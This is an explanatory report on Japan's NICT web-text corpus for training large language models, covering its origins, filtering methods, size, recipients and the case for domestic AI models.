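# NICT's Japanese web corpus and its supply to Japanese developers of large language models

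## What is the programme, and how did it begin?

The National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) is a Japanese public research agency based in Koganei, Tokyo. It keeps Japan's standard time, forecasts space weather, runs cybersecurity exercises, and does research on networks, quantum communication and language technology. In January 2026 it had about 1,669 staff, including part-timers, and about 889 researchers, according to its president, Hideo Ohno (*国立研究開発法人情報通信研究機構における成果と展望*, 2026). The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) oversees the agency, sets its five-year goals and pays it an operating grant, which was 30.05 billion yen in the initial budget for fiscal 2025 (Japanese fiscal years begin in April).

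NICT has been copying pages from the Japanese web for more than fifteen years. Since 2023 MIC has funded it to turn those pages into training material for Japanese companies and researchers who build large language models. The purpose is to build Japan's own capacity to develop such models, and to make the models safer, by giving developers more and cleaner Japanese text than public sources offer.

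A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It computes which word is likely to come next, adds that word, and repeats the process to produce an answer, a summary or a translation. The model actually works with tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens. The network's predictions depend on its parameters, the numerical weights on the connections between its artificial neurons. Large models have billions of parameters.

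Training sets these weights, and its first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns from a large amount of general text before anyone tunes it for a task. NICT (2023) explained why this stage needs little human labour. Software hides a word in a passage, or cuts the passage short, and the model has to supply what is missing. The original text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand. The method needs enormous quantities of text, and much of that text comes from the web. NICT collects web pages with a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically and saves them. All the pages it has saved make up its crawl archive. The NICT corpus is the much smaller body of Japanese text that NICT extracts from the archive by filtering it and removing duplicates.

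### An archive built for answering questions

NICT built this archive before it had any plan to train a chatbot. It collected web pages so that software could find and use the knowledge in them. The best-known result is WISDOM X, a question-answering system that NICT opened to the public on a trial basis in 2015. Users can ask why care for the elderly needs communication robots, or what will happen once quantum computers become practical, and the system extracts answers from web pages rather than composing them. Kentaro Torisawa, a research fellow at NICT, put the number of pages behind it at 16 billion in his 2025 slides on the agency's LLM work, *NICTにおける国産LLM開発の取り組み*.

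In 2021 NICT released a version of WISDOM X that relies on BERT, a type of language model that Google published in 2018. BERT fills in missing words during pretraining, but in use it normally just assigns a text one of a few preset labels. In NICT's example, the model receives the question "How high is Mount Fuji?" with the candidate answer "2,000 metres", and has learned to output NO. It outputs YES for a correct answer. Such a model can pick out the good answers among candidates from billions of pages. NICT pretrained its Japanese versions on text from its own crawl and built models of this kind with up to 20 billion parameters. By the early 2020s it had the archive, a cleaned extract from it, and people who knew how to train models on that extract.

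NICT initially held back from models that generate text. These can produce falsehoods, biased statements and material for misuse, while a model that only chooses among fixed labels seldom produces anything unexpected. NICT wrote in 2023 that it had expected these problems to take time to solve and had therefore treated text generation as basic research, without large-scale work. Torisawa also cited legal concerns, naming Japan's personal information law, and said that NICT changed its policy after ChatGPT appeared. Both accounts date from after the change, when NICT had reason to present its late start as prudence. However, its earlier products fit the explanation. A chatbot that gathers damage reports after disasters, a spoken-dialogue system for elderly care and WISDOM X all worked without generative AI.

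ChatGPT came out in late 2022. According to NICT, Japan's ability to develop generative models became an urgent concern because of the attention ChatGPT drew and the argument that a country weak in such models would fall behind in other fields too. NICT then began to work on generative models in earnest.

### The trial model of 2023

The first result, a language model, was ready in May 2023, and the minister for internal affairs, Takeaki Matsumoto, announced it at a University of Tokyo symposium on 4 July. NICT said the model had 39.7 billion parameters, which it rounded to 40 billion, and was pretrained only on Japanese web text. NICT filtered and processed 40 billion Japanese pages to produce 350 gigabytes of text. That is an average of about nine bytes, or roughly three Japanese characters, per page, so the filtering must have discarded nearly everything. Training took 650.3 hours, about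 27 days, on 128 Nvidia A100 processors. The whole project, including the user interface, took around four months.

That speed was due in large part to NICT's earlier work. The 350 gigabytes were the same low-noise text NICT had used to train its BERT-type models, so the first version of what later became a national data programme came from work on a question-answering system.

NICT acknowledged that the model's Japanese was unpolished and that its output often made little sense. It had put finishing the training run ahead of quality, and because it had trained the model on short passages, the model could process and produce only short texts. NICT had done no fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples to fit a model to a task, and no reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. It said the model was not comparable to ChatGPT. The model could answer questions,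 summarise and translate to some extent, but its output also included invented facts. Asked about a film on Motoori Norinaga, an eighteenth-century scholar, it described a plot and a local screening committee, but as far as NICT could find, neither the film nor the committee exists. NICT called this hallucination, the usual term for an LLM confidently making things up, and suggested that it was the other side of creativity.

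The prototype also included a tool for spotting possible copyright infringement. It searched the training text for sentences resembling the model's output, underlined the match and gave the address of the original page. In its published illustration of the tool, NICT showed only keywords from the matching text, because showing the full text might itself have infringed copyright.

Two remarks in the July announcement point towards the later programme. NICT said it considered 350 gigabytes too little and planned to enlarge the collection, focusing on Japanese, while it trained a second model, with 179 billion parameters, about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. It also said it had already shared its training know-how with a group of researchers in Japan and wanted to do joint research with companies and universities.

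### From a council paper to a budget

The government was by then looking for ways to help domestic developers. Its AI Strategy Council, which brought outside experts together with ministers, issued a provisional paper on AI on 26 May 2023. In *国立研究開発法人情報通信研究機構の第５期中長期目標変更（案）の概要（２）* (2023), MIC later quoted the paper's passage on data. The council compared computing power and data to the infrastructure of AI development and said public support should go to these first. It asked for a mechanism to let Japanese companies and academics use data held by public bodies. The quoted passage does not single out NICT, but according to MIC, hopes for NICT's language data, among the largest collections in Japan, came up in the council's discussions.

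That autumn the ministry turned the idea into a plan, in a two-page paper on access to the data, MIC's *総務省・NICTが整備する学習用言語データのアクセス提供について*. It started from a complaint about supply. Developers who wanted training text they could use easily had to depend on public data that an American organisation had collected, and the Japanese part of that data was wanting in quantity, quality and safety. MIC proposed to:

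- enlarge the stock of training text, chiefly in Japanese;
- develop better methods of cleaning it;
- train trial LLMs on it, as a way of improving its quality;
- set up a framework for giving others access.

The target was 3.5 terabytes within three years, ten times the existing 350 gigabytes and, by MIC's estimate, on the scale of GPT-3. MIC left private companies to build internationally competitive LLMs, and left large computing facilities to arrangements with other ministries. NICT's role was therefore to supply data, and its own models were mainly meant to test that data.

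According to the same paper, NICT had collected the pages for academic research, so MIC proposed to share the text only within joint research with NICT for the time being. Meanwhile, MIC would resolve the legal questions, including those under the personal information and copyright laws, that kept research partners from selling services based on the resulting models and third parties from receiving the data without joint research. MIC also wanted to control who got access, both to keep the data from criminals and to favour development inside Japan. Possible conditions included following government AI guidelines and having a development base in the country.

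NICT's data fitted a wider government policy, though a little awkwardly. On 7 November 2023 the AI Strategy Council decided to offer government data to AI developers. Jiji Press, in *生成AI学習、国のデータ提供 来春にも開発企業へ* (2023), reported a target start of spring 2024, with the first year free. The data included material such as ministry web pages, court rulings and company accounts, which has clear authorship and needs no copyright clearance. NICT is a public body, but its archive consists largely of other people's web pages. Even so, a Cabinet Office plan on AI training data listed NICT's Japanese text as the leading case of restricted data to open to qualified applicants. MIC was considering starting this as joint research around the new year.

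MIC received far more money than it had requested, and received it sooner. For fiscal 2024 the ministry had requested 1 billion yen as a new item, alongside an unspecified part of a 32.01 billion yen total, according to the Cabinet Office's *令和６年度概算要求におけるAI関連予算について*. Before that year began, the government funded the programme through the supplementary budget for fiscal 2023. The Cabinet Office's list of sums granted, *科学技術関係予算（令和5年度補正予算）*, has two lines under the programme's name, for 9.4 billion yen and 599.5 million yen, or about 10 billion yen in total.

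Only part of this money paid for the corpus. The programme's full title covers both training data and the capacity to deal with AI risks, and MIC also tasked NICT with developing technology against risks in generated text, such as false information. Other bodies were to handle images, video and speech, and to run the field trials for text. The smaller budget line may be for those bodies, but both lines have the same title and neither has a breakdown. The corpus therefore received at most ten billion yen from that budget.

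The Cabinet Office's *AI関連の主要な施策について（令和６年度予算）*, which covers the budget adopted for fiscal 2024, gives no separate figure for the programme and includes it in a total of 30.01 billion yen. That total is almost exactly the size of NICT's whole operating grant a year later, which suggests that the work had moved into the agency's ordinary funding, where outsiders cannot separate its cost from other spending. A further supplementary budget followed for fiscal 2024, and Torisawa planned to spend some of it on software that checks LLM output against the web, a related project that uses NICT's web data.

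MIC also had to change the official goals that the government sets for NICT, because those for April 2021 to March 2026 predated ChatGPT. In December 2023 the ministry drafted an amendment to cover the work that the supplementary budget paid for. NICT would prepare and expand language data for LLM development, give developers in Japan access to it, and research countermeasures to LLM risks. The amendment made supplying text to others part of what MIC would judge NICT on. By Ohno's figures, NICT had 44.3 terabytes ready by March 2026, more than twelve times what MIC had first planned.

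### Goals from 2026

Near the end of that period, a 2025 draft of an advisory report for MIC recommended that NICT keep accumulating high-quality Japanese text in its next period and provide it to domestic firms that develop LLMs. The draft also said that NICT had begun supplying data to companies and academics. TELESA, a Japanese telecommunications industry association, quoted these passages in its comments on the draft.

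*国立研究開発法人情報通信研究機構 中長期目標（第６期）* (2026), by MIC and the Ministry of Finance, sets out NICT's new goals for April 2026 to March 2031. To support Japanese companies in developing trustworthy AI, NICT is to strengthen both the preparation of LLM training data and its supply to outside parties. The sentence that says this also covers a system for testing the safety of LLMs. The goals do not replace the old target with a new figure in terabytes. The ministries will assess NICT partly by the number of joint research projects and the number of times others use its facilities, equipment and data, so wider use should count for more than a bigger corpus. NICT is also to consider charging for its test facilities, equipment and data in general, which need not mean a price for the corpus.

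Japan's national AI strategy supports this kind of work in general terms but makes no specific commitment to it. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), the country's first, commits the government to develop and expand high-quality Japanese-language data, "including utilization of existing aggregated data". That description fits NICT's archive well, but the item names only the five ministries and agencies responsible, including MIC, and not NICT itself. The Cabinet adopted a second plan on 14 July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Summary of the Japan's Second AI Basic Plan* (2026). The draft, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026), repeats the commitment almost word for word and adds a new aim of "AI sovereignty", which includes avoiding excessive dependence on particular countries or companies. It gives much more emphasis to AI for particular industries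 and for robots, and to data from factories, hospitals and building sites, than to general Japanese web text.

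## How is the corpus made, and how large and good is it?

By March 2026, NICT had 44.3 terabytes of text ready, which it had taken from about 70 billion web pages after discarding most of the text on them. The corpus is far larger than the main Japanese corpora that other groups have drawn from public web archives. There is much less evidence about its quality than about its size, because NICT has only outlined its method and has released few test results.

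### From web page to training text

NICT collects about 20 million pages a day, mostly in Japanese. By September 2024 its crawl archive held 66 billion pages, which NICT compared to more than four billion paperback books. Collecting that many pages would take nine years at today's rate, but NICT has been crawling for more than fifteen, so it must have worked more slowly at first.

Web pages arrive as HTML, a code that mixes text with layout instructions. NICT removes the code and keeps the Japanese text, but most of that text is of little use for training. A shopping page, for instance, may be almost entirely menus, prices and links. NICT estimated in 2024 that decent prose other than advertising made up only about 2% of web text, and advertising about five times as much. It wanted to remove low-quality text because such text makes an LLM perform worse, even one trained on a great deal of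 data.

Several dozen workers did the first sorting by hand. Over several months, they went through 15,000 web pages, containing 2.75 million sentences, and labelled the text as needed or not needed for training. The pages averaged 183 sentences each, which suggests that many of the "sentences" were headings, menu entries and other fragments. The workers checked only about one page for every 2.5 million that NICT went on to filter, so software had to sort the remaining pages.

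For this NICT used BERT, the type of model already used to choose answers for WISDOM X. BERT converts a passage into numbers that represent each word in the context of the words on both sides. A final layer turns those numbers into a score for each possible label, here "needed" and "not needed". During training, software compares the scores with the workers' labels and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the errors. NICT pointed out in 2023 that such a model can become accurate with relatively few labelled examples because it has already learned Japanese in pretraining. After training, it can sort pages that no worker has seen.

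NICT ran this classifier over 38.1 billion pages and then removed duplicates, which left 22.9 terabytes, according to its summary of a computing project, *LLMの事前学習のための学習環境の構築や環境検証のための小規模なモデルの開発* (2025). Duplicates arise because a crawler returns to the same pages and because websites copy one another. In *日本語LLMの事前学習データの品質・構成が性能に与える影響*, Takahashi, Kurauchi and colleagues (2026) at the telecommunications company NTT found that models performed worse when their training data contained exact duplicates. NICT has not specified how similar two texts must be before it drops one. In 2024 it listed the deduplication method among the matters it still had to examine.

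### Why NICT chose a learned filter

NICT stresses that its corpus was not made with filtering rules written by programmers, but it gives no experiment to show that its own method is better. Okazaki, Hattori and colleagues (2024) did use such rules, described in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models*, to extract the Swallow corpus from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages run by a non-profit organisation. They dropped pages with fewer than 400 characters, less than 20% hiragana (the script used for grammatical particles and endings) or more than 50% katakana (a script common in product names). Other rules set limits on sentence length and on the share of sentences that ended in an ellipsis.

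Such rules take little computing power, and anyone can read them. But they mostly measure a text's form, so they can miss a well-written advertisement whose sentences and mix of scripts are ordinary. A classifier trained on human choices can also use the text's content, which is probably why NICT preferred one after finding so much advertising.

Okazaki and colleagues avoided learned filters because these can introduce unwanted bias. The same concern applies to NICT's classifier, which extends the judgement of a few dozen workers to billions of pages. If those workers tended to reject slang, dialect or forum posts, the corpus will contain less of such text, and no written filtering rule will show the bias. NICT's descriptions include neither the workers' instructions nor the classifier's error rate.

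The NTT study offers some indirect support for a filter that is not too strict. Takahashi and colleagues got better results when they removed only low-quality text and sampled the rest at random than when they selected aggressively on a single measure. When they raised the share of text with a high score for educational value, their models did better on general knowledge but worse overall. NICT's sorting of text into needed and not needed resembles the milder approach if its workers set a low bar for what is needed.

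NICT also chose not to delete every discriminatory phrase or piece of personal information. In 2024 it accepted that some filtering was necessary, but argued that a model trained without such text would be unable to recognise it. Such a model would be less useful for detecting abuse, or for finding names and addresses in a document before someone publishes it. But a model trained on this text may also repeat it, and companies receive whatever personal details remain in the corpus. Okazaki and colleagues filtered harmful content more strictly. They excluded a page if more than 5% of its characters matched a list of banned expressions, and blocked whole websites at a much lower threshold, knowing that they would lose many harmless sites as well.

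In September 2024 NICT still planned to add four kinds of processing:

- detection of "word salad", strings of words that look like sentences but mean nothing;
- stricter identification of the language;
- detection of harmful content;
- detection of personal information.

It is unclear whether NICT has added these filters. Its 2025 project summary mentions only the BERT filter and deduplication, and in 2026 NICT mentioned only extracting clean text. The amount of text kept per page did not fall between the 2024 and 2026 figures, so any new filters must have removed little, unless NICT relaxed something else at the same time.

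### How the corpus grew

| Reported by NICT | Text kept | Pages processed | Average per page | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 350 GB | 40 billion | 9 bytes | not given |
| September 2024 | 22.9 TB | 38.1 billion | 600 bytes | 3.8 trillion (NICT's tokenizer); 8.0 trillion (tiktoken, estimated) |
| Fiscal 2025 | 44.3 TB | 70 billion | 630 bytes | about 17 trillion (tiktoken) |

Between 2023 and 2024 the corpus became 65 times larger, although NICT processed slightly fewer pages, so the increase came from keeping more of each page. NICT had evidently been far more selective when it prepared the earlier text for its BERT-type models.

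The next increase came instead from adding pages. In NICT's *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*, which covers fiscal 2025, the number of pages nearly doubles while the average amount kept from each hardly changes. At 20 million pages a day, NICT would have collected about 11 billion new pages in the eighteen months after September 2024, so most of the additional 32 billion must have been in the archive already.

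NICT now seems to have used up most of that backlog. Crawling at the same rate would add about 4.6 terabytes a year, and probably less, since many new pages repeat old ones. Unless NICT crawls faster or loosens its filter, it would need around ten years to double the corpus again.

The average amount of text kept per page can also be used to check NICT's estimate that only 2% of web text is decent prose. A Japanese character normally takes three bytes, so the 600 bytes kept per page in 2024 are about 200 characters, a short paragraph. If this were 2% of the text, the average page would contain 10,000 characters. Okazaki and colleagues extracted only about 1,370 characters per Japanese page from Common Crawl, though their software was designed to leave out menus and other clutter. Two hundred characters would be about 15% of a page of that length.

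NICT's pages may well be longer. The pages its workers labelled would reach 10,000 characters if their 183 sentences averaged 55 characters each. But the 200 characters remained after deduplication, so the classifier must have accepted more. The most likely explanation is that the filter accepts a good deal of text besides the decent prose in NICT's estimate, perhaps including some advertising. This is only an inference from rounded averages, and knowing the average page length in NICT's archive would settle it.

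The number of tokens in the corpus depends on the tokenizer. NICT's own tokenizer averages about two Japanese characters per token. OpenAI's tiktoken averages slightly less than one, so it produces more than twice as many tokens from the same text. In a summary of NICT's results that MIC published in May 2026, NICT used the tiktoken count of 17 trillion to say that its corpus was larger than the pretraining data, in all languages combined, of Meta's 2024 model Llama 3. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, most of them English. With NICT's own tokenizer, the 44.3 terabytes would be only about 7.4 trillion tokens, if the 2024 ratio still holds.

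The same summary describes a separate collection of instruction data, which teaches a pretrained model to carry out requests. NICT has built 128.7 million examples of 155 kinds, partly by converting labelled data from its BERT work. NICT has also tested its WISDOM X system on the full 44.3 terabytes, up from the 5 terabytes it searched before.

### Other Japanese corpora

Swallow, which Okazaki and colleagues called the largest corpus available for training Japanese LLMs in 2024, contains 312 billion characters from 173 million pages. That is a little under one terabyte, so the NICT corpus is now almost fifty times as large. Swallow is smaller partly because it used only Common Crawl's pages from 2020 to 2023. But NICT also kept more text per page, about 200 characters compared with 116 for every Japanese page that went into Swallow's filters, so the larger size of its corpus isn't evidence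 of a stricter filter.

More recent collections contain more Japanese, but still much less than NICT's. Kurohashi (2025), in *LLM-jp/NII-LLMC*, described FineWeb and its multilingual companion FineWeb2, both drawn from Common Crawl, as the most widely used web corpus. Together they have 20 trillion tokens, of which 1.4%, or about 280 billion, are Japanese. Kurohashi heads the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a Tokyo research institute that hosts the open LLM project LLM-jp. LLM-jp's latest corpus has 19.5 trillion tokens, of which 17.8 trillion are English and only about 700 billion are Japanese, according to NII's *Release of New Japanese LLMs* (2026). The education and science ministry, MEXT (2026), listed all 19.5 trillion as "Japanese corpus" in a table of the project's results, which would make the corpus look larger than NICT's. But NICT's corpus has roughly ten times as much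 Japanese as LLM-jp's when counted with NICT's own tokenizer, and about 24 times as much when counted with tiktoken.

NICT said its 22.9-terabyte corpus was, as far as it knew, the world's largest Japanese pretraining corpus. Its lead in 2024 may have been narrow. Okazaki and colleagues listed 3.3 trillion Japanese tokens in ClueWeb22, a research collection based on a commercial search engine, and 3.8 trillion in NICT's corpus, though the two counts may use different tokenizers. They could not use ClueWeb22 because its terms prevent developers from openly licensing models trained on it. With NICT's corpus at 44.3 terabytes, the claim is easier to accept, at least among corpora whose size is public.

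LLM-jp's corpus is clearly more open than NICT's. NII built it from material that third parties can obtain, including public web data and government and parliamentary documents. NII's project summary for fiscal 2025 lists the corpus, the tokenizer and the development recipe among its published results. Outside researchers can check the corpus for errors, bias or test questions that have leaked into the training text, whereas only NICT and its research partners can check NICT's.

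NICT also estimates that its unfiltered crawl archive contains about five times as much Japanese data as Common Crawl. NICT does not explain the calculation, but page counts give almost the same ratio. Okazaki and colleagues put Common Crawl's total for 2013 to 2023 at 251 billion pages, about 5% of them Japanese, or about 12.6 billion. NICT's archive has 66 billion, a little over five times as many.

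Both archives contain repeated copies of the same pages, which weakens this comparison. When Okazaki and colleagues removed duplicates, keeping the newest copy, less than 20% of the pages from around 2020 remained. The ratio for distinct text could be higher or lower than five, depending on how often NICT revisits pages. Common Crawl has also grown since 2023.

A dedicated Japanese crawler should find text that Common Crawl misses. Common Crawl limits how many addresses it collects from any one domain, so it probably covers some useful sites only in part (Ishihara, 2026, *独自日本語Webコーパス構築のための巡回クロール基盤構築*). Ishihara works for the LLM developer SB Intuitions, which built its own crawler partly for this reason. LY Corporation, the company behind LINE and Yahoo! Japan, has made a corpus called Selenops from about 1.5 billion addresses that it crawled itself (Hirata, *Introduction to the "Selenops"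 Corpus Built from Large-scale Proprietary Crawl Data*). NICT's archive is much larger, but large companies can collect Japanese text without it.

### What evidence is there of quality?

NICT acknowledged in 2024 that only training models on a corpus can show how good it is. Okazaki and colleagues continued training Meta's Llama 2 13B on the Swallow corpus and on other available corpora, and Swallow improved the model's Japanese benchmark scores the most. No published experiment appears to compare the NICT corpus with others in this way.

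NICT ran its own trials to check the computing set-up, estimate training speed and work out a suitable mix of data before attempting a larger model. Between January and March 2025 it trained two models, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, on a 2.7-terabyte sample, about an eighth of the corpus at the time. Both used the architecture of Meta's Llama models and could handle up to 8,192 tokens at once. NICT trained them at the same time on twelve machines of ABCI 3.0, a public Japanese supercomputer for AI, in about 45 to 50 days.

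NICT reported that both runs finished and gave it useful experience, but it published no benchmark scores and listed no papers. It also said that in its many earlier trial models, the quality and quantity of the data and the training settings often changed performance in unexpected ways. It is therefore risky to judge the corpus by its size or by a description of the filter.

The other evidence is even weaker. In March 2025 Torisawa showed several trial models' answers to an odd question about how gambling could help elderly people remember their medicine. He gave the highest mark to the largest model, with 311 billion parameters, although NICT had trained it on the least data, so the result reflects the model's size, if anything. In August 2025 MIC's review council proposed an S, the top grade, for NICT's language research. It cited the 22.9 terabytes as one of its reasons, but it was praising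 the scale of the work and had not tested the text.

NICT did not need the whole corpus for its own largest recent project, a model with 208 billion parameters. In fiscal 2025, it prepared 12 terabytes of Japanese text for the model, including synthetic text (written by software) from the Tokyo AI company Preferred Networks. NICT did not explain how it chose the mixture.

LLM-jp's results also bear on how much Japanese text a good model needs. Its two 2026 models scored 7.54 and 7.82 on the Japanese version of MT-Bench, which uses another AI model to judge answers to varied requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by then an old model, scored 7.29. NII trained its models on a corpus with less than a tenth as much Japanese as NICT's. But it also used a lot of English and further tuning, and MT-Bench tests little knowledge of Japanese culture and society, where NICT expects its corpus to matter most.

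## Who receives the data, and does it make Japan less dependent on foreign AI?

NICT supplies the corpus to companies that do joint research with it. The publicly known partners are KDDI, Preferred Networks and SB Intuitions. Only the work with Preferred Networks has led to models that outsiders can use. These models give Japanese customers a domestic alternative to foreign AI, but no published test shows that NICT's data improved them. Japan's main open LLM project has built competitive models without the data.

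### The terms of supply

In 2023 MIC limited supply of the data to joint research for the time being, but aimed to allow commercial use and supply outside joint research later. As examples of access conditions, it suggested that recipients follow AI guidelines, have a development base in Japan, offer commercial services in the country and have an organisation that could take responsibility. MIC intended to work out the details later, using the rules for other state-funded research as a guide.

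Neither MIC nor NICT appears to have published a final set of conditions, so it is unclear which of the suggested conditions, if any, are in force. There also seems to be no public list of recipients, no price and no standard contract, so each partner presumably negotiates its own terms. The known partners are all Japanese companies that develop AI in Japan, so they would probably meet the suggested conditions whether or not NICT imposes them.

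At least one partner already uses the results commercially. Preferred Networks sells access to PLaMo 3.0 Prime, which it developed from models it had made in joint research with NICT. NICT describes PLaMo 3.0 Prime as the company's own development and not a direct result of the project, but mentions it alongside the project's results, so NICT evidently accepts this use.

There is no sign yet that NICT supplies the data outside joint research. Torisawa said in March 2025 that NICT was providing companies and others with up to 22.9 terabytes, the whole corpus at the time, together with its trial models. He did not name the recipients, but "up to" suggests that some got less.

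### The known partners

KDDI, one of Japan's largest mobile operators, is the earliest known partner. It began joint research with NICT in 2024 on suppressing hallucinations, the trade news site Mobile World Live reported. They planned to combine data from the more than 60 billion pages NICT had collected with KDDI's technology for controlling false output. They also wanted models to handle map images and related information about buildings. KDDI had a commercial interest in this work because it had formed an alliance with the AI start-up Elyza in March 2024 to launch a generative AI platform. No model from the joint research appears to be public.

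Preferred Networks, which makes the PLaMo models, has received data from NICT and has also given it synthetic text for NICT's 208-billion-parameter model. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the company had already used large amounts of synthetic text to partly make up for a shortage of data, the problem that MIC's programme was meant to solve.

On 18 September 2025 Preferred Networks announced a basic agreement with NICT and the cloud company Sakura Internet to build an "ecosystem" for safe domestic AI in harmony with Japanese society. The partnership's latest step concerns testing, not the supply of text. In October 2026 the three said they would put into practical use a NICT system that continually tests generative AI with borderline questions (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026, *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す*). They hope to run it from the next fiscal year.

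SB Intuitions, a SoftBank subsidiary that develops the Sarashina models, began joint research with NICT on 18 February 2026. According to NICT (2026), SB Intuitions trains the models on SoftBank's computers and works on alignment, which means adjusting a model to act in line with human values. It also develops guardrails, which are filters that block inappropriate requests and answers. NICT contributes "linguistic resources", prepares data to make the models safer, and develops ways to detect and suppress inappropriate output.

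NICT did not say how much text SB Intuitions would receive, or whether the "linguistic resources" include the whole corpus. SB Intuitions has built its own web crawler, so it may need NICT's safety research more than the web pages NICT has collected.

### What has come out of it

NICT trained its 208-billion-parameter model from scratch in fiscal 2025, on 12 terabytes of Japanese text. It wanted a model faithful to Japanese culture and identity. However, it has published no benchmark scores and no test of that faithfulness, and it does not appear to have released the model for download.

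The PLaMo 3 NICT series is easier to examine. Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 3* collection, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, first offered versions with 2, 8 and 31 billion parameters. The company later added a new 31-billion-parameter version labelled 2604, probably for April 2026, and described its training in Preferred Networks' *PLaMo 3 NICT 2604 31B Base*, the model card. It first trained a model with 120 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, in two phases. It then distilled this into the smaller one, which means that the smaller model learned to imitate the larger one's output. The 120-billion-parameter model learned from this mix:

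| Type of data | Phase 1 (2.625 trillion tokens) | Phase 2 (0.375 trillion tokens) | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45% | 35% | 1.31 trillion |
| Japanese | 30% | 40% | 0.94 trillion |
| Program code | 15% | 15% | 0.45 trillion |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 0.30 trillion |

Less than a third of the data was Japanese, and English made up the largest share. Preferred Networks does not state on the card how much of the Japanese text came from NICT. Some of it may have come from FineWeb2, which the company lists among its sources.

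Even if NICT supplied all of the Japanese text, the model used only a small part of the corpus. With NICT's tokenizer, 0.94 trillion tokens would be about 5.6 terabytes, a quarter of the corpus's size in 2024 and an eighth of its present size. The estimate is rough because Preferred Networks uses a different tokenizer, but the company was clearly not limited by the amount of text NICT had.

People can download the 2604 model, but it is not open source in the usual sense. Personal and academic use is free. Commercial users must register if they and their affiliated companies each have annual revenue of 1 billion yen or less. Other commercial users need a separate commercial licence. The same terms apply to any model trained on PLaMo's output.

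Hugging Face showed only 31 downloads of the 2604 model in a month. This is a poor measure of demand, because its developer has not tuned the model for conversation and directs users who want a tuned model to PLaMo 3.0 Prime.

The card contains no benchmark scores either. The best available results are for PLaMo 3.0 Prime, which Preferred Networks released on 22 June 2026 without publishing its weights. Morishige (2026) summarised them in *I tried PLaMo 3.0 Prime*. The model matched or beat similarly priced competitors, including GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in following instructions, dialogue, using software tools and medicine, and it did especially well on Japanese medical and legal tests. These are good results against the cheaper foreign models, with which the company is competing.

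It is unclear how much NICT's corpus contributed to the model's performance, because Preferred Networks also changed the model's design and later training, and added a mode in which it reasons at length before answering. In May 2025, four months before the agreement with NICT, the company had already advertised an earlier PLaMo Prime as having some of the best Japanese in the world. Measuring the corpus's contribution would require training two otherwise identical models, one with NICT's text and one without. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

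### NICT's case for domestic models

Kiyonori Ohtake of NICT set out the argument for domestic models in September 2024, and Torisawa repeated much of it six months later. Because foreign developers train their models mainly on English, Ohtake argued, those models could drown out Japan's culture, identity and point of view if the Japanese come to rely on them. Torisawa added that Japan's entertainment and tourism industries could lose what makes them distinctive and disappear, and wondered whether, in a few generations, anyone would be able to tell Japanese animation from Disney's.

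General tests of Japanese give this fear little support. On the Japanese MT-Bench, where the two LLM-jp models scored 7.54 and 7.82, NII also tested two small foreign models that anyone can download. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 7.33 and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 7.14. On a broader collection of 42 Japanese and English datasets, the Japanese and foreign models performed about equally in Japanese. Foreign models trained mostly on other languages can evidently write and understand Japanese well. (NII used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to mark the MT-Bench answers, so it relied on a foreign model even to measure its own.)

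But a model can write fluent Japanese and still describe Japan as an outsider would. That is NICT's concern, and these tests hardly measure it. A useful test might ask models about disputed history, local customs or etiquette and have Japanese readers judge the answers. NICT's cultural argument is plausible but will remain untested until NICT publishes results of this kind for its 208-billion-parameter model.

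The economic argument is that Japanese users pay foreign companies for AI, and Ohtake compared a country in that position to a "digital serf". More Japanese text will reduce those payments only if customers choose domestic products, and that choice depends more on price and performance than on where the training data came from.

The government is trying to create some of that demand. The Digital Agency, which is responsible for the state's computer systems, described a trial of models from NTT Data, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks for its own staff in *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. It hopes that steady government orders will encourage private investment. The trial used PLaMo 2.0, which predates the series made with NICT, so the government had domestic models to buy even without the corpus.

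Ohtake's third concern was supply. He acknowledged that developers could take a free foreign model and tune it for Japanese, but questioned whether Japan should depend on others for the core technology. His examples of the risk were the American software company VMware, which had suddenly stopped selling through computer makers, and the worldwide failure of Windows machines. He also warned that if Japan did not build its own technology and know-how now, it would never be able to make its own AI.

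Tuning avoids more of these risks than the examples suggest. Okazaki's laboratory at the Institute of Science Tokyo has produced GPT-OSS Swallow, a Japanese version of OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss. The software company FIXER is working with the laboratory to put it into "Sovereign GaiXer", a product that customers in finance, healthcare and public services run on their own machines, according to PR Times' *FIXER Partners with Institute of Science Tokyo* (2026). OpenAI cannot switch off a copy that a hospital already has, and the hospital pays OpenAI no usage fees. OpenAI could still stop releasing new versions or change their licence, and the tuned model would then gradually fall behind newer models.

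Ohtake's point about know-how is stronger. A team that only tunes models learns little about choosing data for pretraining or keeping a large training run stable for weeks. NICT and Preferred Networks have gained that experience by training from scratch. Even so, they are only partly independent, because a domestic corpus replaces just one of the foreign components. NICT trained its first large model on American processors and used Meta's architecture for its later pilot models, and NII used the designs of Llama 2 and Qwen3 for the LLM-jp models.

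Companies could also use NICT's corpus to continue training a foreign model, as Okazaki and colleagues did with the Swallow corpus and Llama 2. This would cost far less than training a model from scratch. Many companies would get better Japanese models sooner, but they would still depend on the foreign models that NICT wants Japan to avoid.

Ohtake also argued that domestic models are the only defence against fake news from foreign ones. He showed a NICT model rebutting the claim that Japan's health ministry was using Covid vaccines to reduce the population. He conceded that the model was not yet good enough, and expected more training data and tuning to improve it. It is unclear why this requires a Japanese model, since a foreign model with accurate information could write the same rebuttal. His argument is stronger when a foreign developer or government has an interest in the falsehood,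 because its model might then refuse to correct it.

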